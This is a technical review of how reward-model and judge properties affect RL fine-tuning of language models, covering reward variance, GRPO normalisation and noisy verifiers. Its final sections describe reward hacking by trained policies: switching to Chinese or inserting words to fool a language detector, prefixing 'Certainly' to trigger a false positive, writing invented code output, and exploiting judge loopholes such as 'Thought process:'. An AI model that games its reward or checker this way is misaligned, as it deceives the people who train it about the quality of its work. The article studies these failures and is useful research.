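The combined measure predicts true quality best. This fits the covariance formula from the four-answer example, which implies that a useful judge must both separate answers by wide margins and rank them in a reasonable order.

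A benchmark of ready-made responses would have been misleading here, because it would rank the five trained models in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy on the policy's own responses. Training with the models that had high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy worked poorly, and tended to raise the judge's score while lowering true quality.

### How much depends on the compressed model

The negative correlations for accuracy come largely from the compressed model, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999 by the figures in the table. Adding the compressed model changes this to −0.69, so anything that goes with high variance then appears to go with low accuracy. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy need not be negatively correlated with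 the gain in other sets of reward models.

Comparing the five trained models therefore can't establish whether variance or on-policy accuracy made some better than others. Only the compressed model separates the two, and it is artificial. Its scores are useless on half of the prompts, and its average variance of 0.111 implies a variance of about 0.22 on the other half, close to ArmoRM's 0.256. In effect, the policy was learning from half as many prompts. This is good evidence that margins matter, but it only weakly indicates how much they matter among reward models that developers would use.

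With six cases, the correlations are also imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83 and from −0.89 to 0.69 for the correlation of −0.28. Razin and colleagues ran four more versions of the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, and the link between variance and true quality was weaker in all of them. The last three columns show correlations with the gain in true quality.

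| Version | Variance and gain in judge's score | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores scaled differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true quality | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

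In the last version, the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance could hardly distinguish them. Overall, variance reliably predicts how fast the judge's own score rises, but it predicts true quality well only when combined with accuracy.

### High variance with low accuracy

A second set of experiments used four public reward models and several starting policies. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, shows what happens when the margins are wide but often point the wrong way. These are the results with Pythia-1B as the policy:

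| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Gain in judge's score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 | 0.108 |

In the RLOO runs, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance, the lowest on-policy accuracy and the largest gain in its own score with all six policies. With the two Pythia policies, it also produced the smallest gain in true quality by a clear margin. With the four Llama policies, its gain in true quality was the smallest or among the smallest, but the differences from the next-worst reward model were small.

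Variance didn't predict which reward model would work best in training either. With Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models and produced the largest gain in true quality, though its lead over RM-Tulu-V2-8B was within the variation between runs. Variance includes all differences in score, whether or not they correspond to differences in quality. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of scoring error, even though Shang and colleagues prove that some errors can speed up the rise in true quality.

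The same experiments partly support the third theorem. Each of the three policies with about a billion parameters had a different best reward model. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was best for one of the Llama policies, although it scored only 74.5 on the original RewardBench, compared with 88.4 and 90.9 for the two GRM models. But GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for all three policies with about three billion parameters, once by a negligible margin. A good reward model may therefore suit many policies, though the theorem proves that there are exceptions.

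### Larger rewards and higher learning rates

As with Judge A's scores in the four-answer example, when small margins slow training, multiplying the rewards by ten or raising the learning rate helps only if the margins are similarly small on every prompt. Otherwise the low-variance prompts still contribute almost nothing to the total gradient. Adam, the standard optimizer, has the same limitation because it adapts the step size to the gradient of the whole batch.

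Razin, Zhou and colleagues tried higher learning rates on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text. The policy was an older, small language model that often continued the passage instead of answering the question, so for many questions nearly all its likely responses had the same low reward.

| Training | Reward on test questions |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, usual learning rate | 0.116 |
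| 10 times the learning rate | 0.020 |
| 100 times | 0.048 |
| 1,000 times | 0.012 |
| Supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning | 0.544 |

Very high learning rates can destabilize training for other reasons, so these results don't isolate the effect of low variance, but none of the higher rates helped. Sampling more varied responses didn't help much either. Supervised fine-tuning worked much better because the fine-tuned policy produced some good answers, which the reward could distinguish from the bad ones. After fine-tuning on only 1% of the questions, with 40% of the usual training steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward on training questions that it reached after full fine-tuning.

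Multiplying the rewards also magnifies noise. When the true gradient is close to zero, an estimate from a few samples may consist mostly of chance differences, and a larger multiplier increases these as much as it increases the true gradient. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards didn't change their results. They suggest either combining scaling with more samples per prompt or training reward models to produce wider margins.

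GRPO divides by each prompt's own standard deviation, which corrects for differences in reward spread between prompts but doesn't remove noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that common reward models give almost the same score to different images made from one prompt, and that after the division the policy optimizes for those tiny differences while the images get worse.

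*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the spacing of the scores instead of multiplying them all by the same number. For each group of responses, the method finds the scores with the greatest possible variance that keep the same average, stay within a fixed range and never reverse the order of two responses. It always moves the best responses to the top of the range and the worst to the bottom, with at most one value in between. If the range is 0 to 1 and the four responses count equally, Judge A's scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 become 1, 1, 0.06 and 0. This removes the difference between the two best answers while widening the other margins.

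In tests with a Pythia policy and the two GRM reward models, this method reached a higher ArmoRM score than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel a uniform increase in the margins, so the improvement must come from the new spacing of the scores, not simply from their larger variance.

### Longer training

The correlations in the main experiment come from very early in training. In the software that Razin and colleagues used, a full pass over the prompts took two epochs, so after one epoch the policy had seen only half of them. Reward variance matters most at this stage, when the question is how fast the policy moves.

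Accuracy matters more over more epochs. True quality rose faster at first with the imperfect reward models than with ArmoRM itself, but it leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. By then, the policy had made most of the improvements that raise both the judge's score and true quality, and further gains in score came increasingly from the judge's errors. Policies trained with the more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of true quality with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A judge with wide margins and moderate accuracy may therefore work better for a short run, and a more accurate judge with narrower margins for a long one.

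## Group normalization: ties, scale and noise

GRPO handles narrow margins by scaling each response's score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and the judge scores them 7, 8, 6, 7, 9, 5, 7 and 7. Subtracting the average of 7 leaves 0, 1, −1, 0, 2, −2, 0 and 0. The squares of these deviations average 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.12. Dividing the deviations by it gives advantages of 0, 0.89, −0.89, 0, 1.79, −1.79, 0 and 0. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so the update makes the fifth response more likely and the sixth less likely.

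Training programs usually add a small constant δ, such as 0.0001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a second judge scores the same responses 0.507, 0.508, 0.506, 0.507, 0.509, 0.505, 0.507 and 0.507. The differences are a thousandth as large as the first judge's, but the advantages shrink by only about 8%, and without δ they wouldn't shrink at all. The policy can learn about as fast from the second judge as from the first, so normalization seems to solve the problem of low reward variance.

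### Seven equal scores and one higher

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also enlarges meaningless differences. Suppose seven responses have the same score and the eighth scores higher by d. The average is d/8 above the score of the seven, so the deviations are 7d/8 for the higher response and −d/8 for the others, and the standard deviation is √7·d/8, or about 0.33d. The division cancels d, so the higher response has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and the others have about −0.38, whether d is 1 or 0.01.

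The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65. An advantage that large is reasonable when the one correct solution scores 1 point higher than seven wrong ones. But if the judge happens to give 0.81 to one of eight equally good essays and 0.80 to the rest, the policy gets just as strong a push toward that essay. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages in the two cases would be 0.875 and 0.00875.

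Bay and Yearick prove that for rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update for one prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where k of the G responses are correct, σ is the group's standard deviation, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of log-probability for correct and incorrect responses. Since GRPO ignores scale, the formula also covers any group with only two different scores. One response against seven gives σ = 0.33, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. The accidental gap of 0.01 therefore gets two-thirds of the largest possible weight.

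### Groups with identical scores

When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the scores have no effect on the policy. If the policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, an accurate checker gives all G answers in a group the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With eight answers per problem, 44% of the groups would have equal scores, and with 64 answers, 17% still would.

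The policy can still change on such a prompt, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the scores. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on games, mathematics and other tasks, and sorted the prompts by reward variance. On prompts with lower variance, the gradient from the rewards was smaller, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was about the same. They argue that this can gradually erase the connection between a model's reasoning and the problem, even while the reasoning remains varied.

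A lenient judge can cause uniformity even when the responses differ. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to write reasoning that a second, fixed model uses to produce an answer. Half of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The other half is a judge's score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score c, the expected reward is

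$$\tfrac12(1+c)\,q \;-\; \tfrac12\,c\,q_0$$

where q is the success rate with the reasoning and $q_0$ the rate without it. Because $q_0$ is the same for the whole group, subtracting the mean removes the second term. The division then removes the factor (1 + c). What remains is the ranking by success rate alone, so the judge adds nothing to it.

A prompted 7B judge came close to this in practice, giving the top score to 573 of 600 logged responses. The planner trained with this judge averaged 51.5% on code tests, compared with 52.3% when correctness was the only reward. A reward model trained to distinguish good reasoning from subtly flawed versions raised the average to 54.9%.

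The 27 lower scores would cause a separate problem if such a judge supplied the entire reward. If scores were independent, all eight responses would get the top score in 69% of groups of eight. In another 26%, seven responses would get the top score and one would get a lower score. The lower-scored response would have an advantage of −2.65, however small the deduction.

### Signal and noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* treats each score as true quality plus random error, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error has variance τ². The variance of the scores in a group is then about Var(f) + τ². After the division, the variance of the advantages is always 1, and it has two parts:

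$$1 \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2} + \frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

The first part comes from quality and the second from noise. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, the second part is close to 1.

Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. On one prompt, the responses differ clearly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in true quality. On another, they are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Noise accounts for 6% of the variance in the first group's advantages and 96% in the second's. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives both groups the same variance, so noise accounts for 51% of the variance across the two prompts. If the developer only subtracts the mean, noise still accounts for 96% of the variance in the second group's advantages, but those advantages are a quarter as large as the first group's,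 so the noise share across both prompts falls to 11%.

The experimenters tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division. The reward was a reward model's score, either alone or multiplied by a measure of how much the response differed from the others in its group. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, with division | Without | Creative writing, with division | Without |
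|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division helped in five of six comparisons, and the one decline is well within the margin of error. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, as expected from the argument, because those rewards have no noise. However, the experiment didn't measure the reward model's noise, and removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates, so some of the gain may have another cause.

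Wang and colleagues derive a minimum for the error in GRPO's gradient estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2$$

If the noise stays the same, halving the reward variance doubles this minimum error. But the ratio τ²/Var(r) can't exceed 1, because Var(r) includes the noise. As the differences in quality disappear, the minimum error therefore levels off, while the true gradient keeps shrinking toward zero.

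They also limit the ratio of the true gradient to its typical error. The same proof gives a tighter limit if it uses only the variance of true quality:

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \;\le\; \sqrt{G}\,\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sd}(f)}{\tau}$$

With eight responses, the limit is 11.3 for the first prompt in the example and 0.57 for the second. Rescaling one prompt's advantages only changes how much that prompt counts relative to others, and can't improve this ratio.

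Wang and colleagues split prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, into quarters by reward variance and trained one agent on each. Success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two highest-variance quarters, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two lowest. The noise in these tasks comes from the environment and sampling, not from a judge, but a judge's noise would enter the formulas in the same way.

### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

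Bay and Yearick classify three popular methods by what they do with the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, while Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does not. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) divides as GRPO does but discards uniform groups and samples more prompts to replace them. A fourth option is to divide by the whole batch's standard deviation. The table applies all four to the two prompts above, calculating the batch's standard deviation from the centered scores.

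| Method | Spread of advantages, clear differences | Spread, near-equal responses | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| DAPO | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.21 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Batch-level scaling | 1.37 | 0.34 | 11% |

DAPO discards only groups whose scores are exactly equal, so it does not help with the second group, whose scores are nearly equal. It can also fill a batch with a judge's mistakes. If the policy never solves a problem, a perfect checker gives all eight answers a zero, and DAPO discards the group. A judge that approves 10% of wrong answers gives the group mixed scores 57% of the time, and DAPO then keeps the group, although every positive score in it is an error.

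Wang and colleagues use a stricter filter, which keeps only the highest-variance prompts that together account for 90% of the total variance. Averaged over four tasks, the gains they report are 2.4 points with GRPO, 2.9 with DAPO and 0.8 with Dr. GRPO. The smaller gain with Dr. GRPO would fit if part of the benefit comes from removing groups whose advantages GRPO and DAPO would have enlarged by dividing by the group's standard deviation. But PPO, which doesn't divide by it either, gained the most, at 6.9 points, so this can't be the whole explanation. The filter also doesn't distinguish noise from differences in quality, and its advantage disappeared when they made one of the games almost entirely random.

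When rewards are reliable, leaving out the division by σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, slows learning on hard problems. For rewards of 0 and 1, the update is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO. A group with one success in eight therefore gets 66% as much weight as an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems with realistic starting difficulties. After 150 steps, the success rate on the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start was 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. DAPO learned fastest, but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

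Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that even GRPO gives too little credit for rare successes. If correct answers earn a reward of 1, incorrect answers earn 0, and the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.95 before division by the standard deviation. But a group of eight with at least one correct answer has an average reward of at least 0.125, so the advantage is at most 0.875. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct this. The result is at most 2.65, while the policy's true mean and standard deviation would give 4.36.

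### Finer scales and averaged scores

A developer whose judge produces too many ties may ask it for ratings from 0 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, or average its ratings over several calls. Under GRPO, each tie broken this way can produce a full-sized update. In Landesberg's best-of-n tests, averaging broke most of the ties but barely raised accuracy, so many of the new differences were probably noise.

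Averaging judge calls can make GRPO noisier. Suppose eight responses are equally good, and the judge approves each one with a probability of 90%. With one call per response, all eight scores are identical in 43% of groups, and those groups produce no update. With the average of five calls, the scores are identical in only 1.5% of groups, so nearly every group produces an update based entirely on noise. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.30 to 0.13.

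Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied a similar problem with human votes. They trained models to recommend films, books and music in reply to Reddit requests that several people had answered. The reward for a title can be 1 if anyone named it and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of people who named it. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With shares, a title that one person in 40 named can have the same advantage as one that all 40 named.

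In one run that used shares as rewards with group scaling, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. However, a run that used a different model and controlled list length trained normally and matched the results of the 0-or-1 reward, so the fortyfold amplification is a worst case. Shares also trained steadily with batch-level scaling, though group scaling gave better results for both kinds of reward in tests with a 2B model. When Li and colleagues rewarded each list against the titles from one person at a time, group scaling did better than batch-level scaling in six of ten settings and worse in the other four. This near-even split is consistent with the small factor of 1.51 for rewards of 0 and 1.

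### How reliable the judge has to be

Han and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the chance of a judge scoring two responses in the wrong order is at most the sum of the scores' noise variances divided by the square of the true gap. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of 0.2 gives a limit of 12.5%. For a gap of 0.01, the inequality guarantees nothing, and with normally distributed noise the judge would put the worse response first 44% of the time.

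How much this matters depends on the variant. Suppose a developer wants noise to account for at most 20% of the variance of the advantages across the two example prompts. With Dr. GRPO or batch-level scaling, the judge's noise can have a standard deviation of up to 0.07, a limit the original judge meets. With GRPO or DAPO, the limit is about 0.008, because the near-equal responses count as much as the others. Reaching that limit by averaging would take 38 independent judge calls per response.

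Exact ties are an easier solution for GRPO and DAPO. With these methods, a judge that can't rank near-equal responses does no harm if it gives them identical scores. The developer can create such ties by scoring some responses repeatedly, measuring how much the scores vary, and setting the advantages to zero in any group whose scores differ by no more than that. This only removes errors that change from call to call. If the judge gives every longer answer an extra 0.01, repeated scoring will show no variation, and GRPO will scale the 0.01 up to a full-sized advantage for longer answers.

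## Which judge errors harm reinforcement learning

A judge that reliably scores the best candidates highest is good enough for best-of-n, but policy gradient training uses every sampled response, and the responses the policy produces more often have more influence. Early in training, most samples are mediocre or bad. A judge that gives poor and terrible answers similar scores then gives the policy little guidance, and a judge that overrates a common kind of poor answer trains the policy to write more of them.

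### A judge tested on the wrong comparisons

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trained a policy to land a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) on the left half of a landing pad. Every 20 time steps, a language model read descriptions of how several attempts continued from that point and ranked them. These rankings were the policy's only feedback. Before training, Yu tested the judge on pairs of left and right landings, and it picked the left one 98% of the time. In the five training runs that followed, the spacecraft crashed in every episode.

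An untrained policy almost always crashes, so the judge mostly had to compare one crash with another, which the test hadn't covered. The descriptions also left out speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. After Yu added these details, the policy learned the requirement, finishing on the left in 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash. But it landed in only 27% of episodes, while a policy trained on comparisons from an oracle that knew the true objective landed in 92%. The judge agreed with the oracle on 60% to 69% of the comparisons it made during training.

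Yu links the remaining gap to nearly equal crashes, which the judge ordered correctly only 53% of the time. But errors on clearly different crashes, which the judge ordered correctly only 78% of the time, may have contributed more. When Yu flipped about 25% of the oracle's labels on the ordinary landing task, concentrating the flips on near-ties barely changed the final return (258, against 262 without flips), but spreading them evenly over all pairs cut it to 70.

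### Which responses gain probability

In the four-answer example, each answer's logit moved at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Shang and colleagues also cover policies whose answers share features. Each answer y has a feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the policy's parameters θ. Training then moves the logit at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle = \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

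where A is the advantage. The sum is a spillover: making one answer more likely also raises the logits of answers with similar features. The analysis assumes a single prompt, fixed features, exact gradients and very small steps.

From this equation, Shang and colleagues work out which errors matter.

| Judge's error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Little, because the response loses probability anyway |
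| Wrong score for a very unlikely response | Little |
| Poor response scored above the best one | The policy may learn to write the poor response |
| Common, poor response given a middling score | The policy may stall on it |
| Common, mediocre response scored too low | The policy may reach the best response sooner |

The last row is the surprising one. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 30% of the time, and each of 69 bad answers 1% of the time. Their true qualities are 1, 0.8 and −1, and they share no features. Under a perfectly accurate judge, the average score is −0.44, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one 1.24. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one. Because probabilities must sum to one, the mediocre answer's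 faster rise at first reduces the best answer's probability, by about 9% per unit of training time.

If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average, and its probability grows from the start at about 2% per unit of time. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. But in the example, average true quality rises quickly under the accurate judge and at first falls slightly under the inaccurate one, so the error helps only in a long run. It may not help at all if the two answers have similar features, because learning the mediocre answer then also makes the best one more likely.

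The proof guarantees that errors on unlikely responses have little effect up to a chosen training time, but only if the responses' starting probability is below a maximum that shrinks exponentially with that time. If feature vectors have a length of at most 1, this maximum shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 per unit of time. The theorem therefore can't rule out that a rare, overrated response takes over in a long training run.

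### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy, which excuses a wrong order if every response that should have lost scores below the average of the policy's own responses to the prompt. In symbols, a judge gets an example right if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(x,y^+),\; \bar r(x)\,\}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, the $y_k^-$ are the others and $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score. A weighted version also gives less weight to examples with responses the policy is unlikely to write.

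In one experiment, four small policies were trained with each of 13 reward models, with ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. Harm-aware accuracy typically predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

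The correlations may be weak partly because the metric can fail to penalize too many errors. A judge that scored every response in the test set below the policy's average would get 100%, however it ranked them.

### When partial credit gets in the way

The same theory applies to rewards that a developer designs on purpose. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only that instruction, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the policy initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

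Partial credit sometimes works better. With some uneven pairs of instructions, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit but failed to with the all-or-nothing reward. If the policy almost never follows both instructions, the all-or-nothing reward gives nearly every response a zero and provides almost no signal. The finding matters for judges that grade on a scale, because a generous middle grade for a common kind of half-right answer works like partial credit.

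### Random errors and the reward gap

The calculation is simpler for a judge that only marks answers right or wrong. Suppose its false positive rate is a, its false negative rate is b, and its errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. The expected reward is then 1 − b for a right answer and a for a wrong one. The difference is the reward gap:

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

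Subtracting the prompt's average reward removes the part of the reward common to all answers, so the average policy gradient is the gradient under a perfect judge multiplied by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. With a false positive rate of 0.10 and a false negative rate of 0.20, J is 0.70. Halving the false positive rate raises J to 0.75, and halving the false negative rate raises it to 0.80. In best-of-n with large pools, by contrast, halving the false positive rate helped far more.

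With GRPO, which judge errors do the most harm also depends on how hard the prompt is. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. On a hard prompt, reducing false positives also reduces the total number of approvals, which lowers σ. The table gives J/σ for the same judge at three success rates of the policy.

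| Judge | J | 5% of answers right | 30% right | 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 2.05 | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| Half the false positives | 0.75 | 2.65 | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| Half the false negatives | 0.80 | 2.31 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

False positives matter more than false negatives on hard prompts and less on easy ones. The two matter about equally at a success rate of 30%.

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and adding random errors to the unit test results. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

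| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training helped when J was positive, had almost no effect when J was zero, and destroyed the policy's ability when J was negative. The two rows with J = 0.3 differ in the direction the GRPO formula predicts. At the initial success rate, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

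In the theory, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and noise only delays it. Real training stops earlier, and a KL penalty makes the final accuracy depend on J as well. Policies also differ in how much noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still positive at 0.4.

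It also matters whether errors affect a whole group of responses or each response separately. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems and reversed 10% of the test results. When they reversed the results of whole groups, the best validation score averaged 0.891, close to the 0.900 with correct results. When they reversed each response's results separately, it averaged 0.864, though from only two runs. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so with 10% of groups reversed, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size. Separate errors scramble the order of responses within a group.

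### Errors that the policy learns to trigger

Real judges often make systematic errors, which depend on features of the response such as its format or wording. The policy can learn to produce or avoid those features, so the error rates change during training. Suppose a judge approves every response that contains a certain phrase and is otherwise always right. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at the start, J is 0.99. But a wrong answer with the phrase gets a higher reward than one without it, so the phrase becomes more common during training. Once every response contains it, the judge approves everything, and J is 0.

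In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise correct checker of decimal arithmetic and used it to train two language models. Most false negatives only delayed learning, because the models found ways around them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. If the checker rejects every answer to some kind of question, a model can't get around the errors and learns nothing from those questions.

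*Checking the Checkers* found that false positives did lasting harm. When the checker approved any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions, but its accuracy stopped improving too early and ended at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output, and its final accuracy was 0.6%.

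Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the policy produces the trigger at the start and whether responses containing it tend to be better or worse than average. Rewarding a common trigger usually led to a plateau if the trigger went with good answers, and it led to collapse if the trigger went with bad ones. Rare triggers that went with bad answers tended to disappear, which is consistent with Shang and colleagues' finding on unlikely responses.

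A checker that makes fewer mistakes at the start can still produce worse results. In another test, the checker approved answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy plateaued. Allowing errors on only one side halved the accepted range and reduced the checker's initial mistakes, but the results were worse, probably because the checker pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

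Judges can cause the same decline even when nobody planted their errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30B judge, the policy's validation score peaked at 0.871. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the score the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the 4B judge's approvals were wrong. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two judges scored different responses, so the comparison doesn't prove that false positives caused the decline.

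### Which flaw the policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one to be exploited from its exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded responses with the flaw in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \Pr(\text{policy writes the pattern}) \times \Pr(\text{judge approves it})$$

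With N = 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge approves 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of responses and that the judge approves 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

Experiments with GRPO training against language-model judges of mathematics tested 14 known patterns, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with no answer. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge approved most often was first in only six. Judge accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. Of two related judges, policies exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

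Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the judges approved about a fifth of all responses early in training. On these problems, an approved response that uses an exploitative pattern is one of the few rewarded in its group, so its GRPO advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A pattern also gains an advantage on average only if the judge approves it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. In one run, the policy did not adopt a pattern that the judge approved 30% of the time, because the judge already approved 26% of ordinary responses.

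The original policy almost never produced these patterns (19 cases in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. Six further runs with only 3% to 4% gave the same result, but three runs without any added patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments show which flaw comes first once the policy writes such patterns, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

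### Updating the judge during training

If a policy exploits a fixed judge, the developer can correct the judge and continue training, but blocking a single pattern achieves little. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the first exploited pattern blocked. In both, the policy exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

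Retraining the judge on its mistakes works better, at least against the flaws covered by its new training data. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that approved certain meaningless responses. As a result, 5 of 10 training runs on one mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on tokens known to fool it cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A fresh search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

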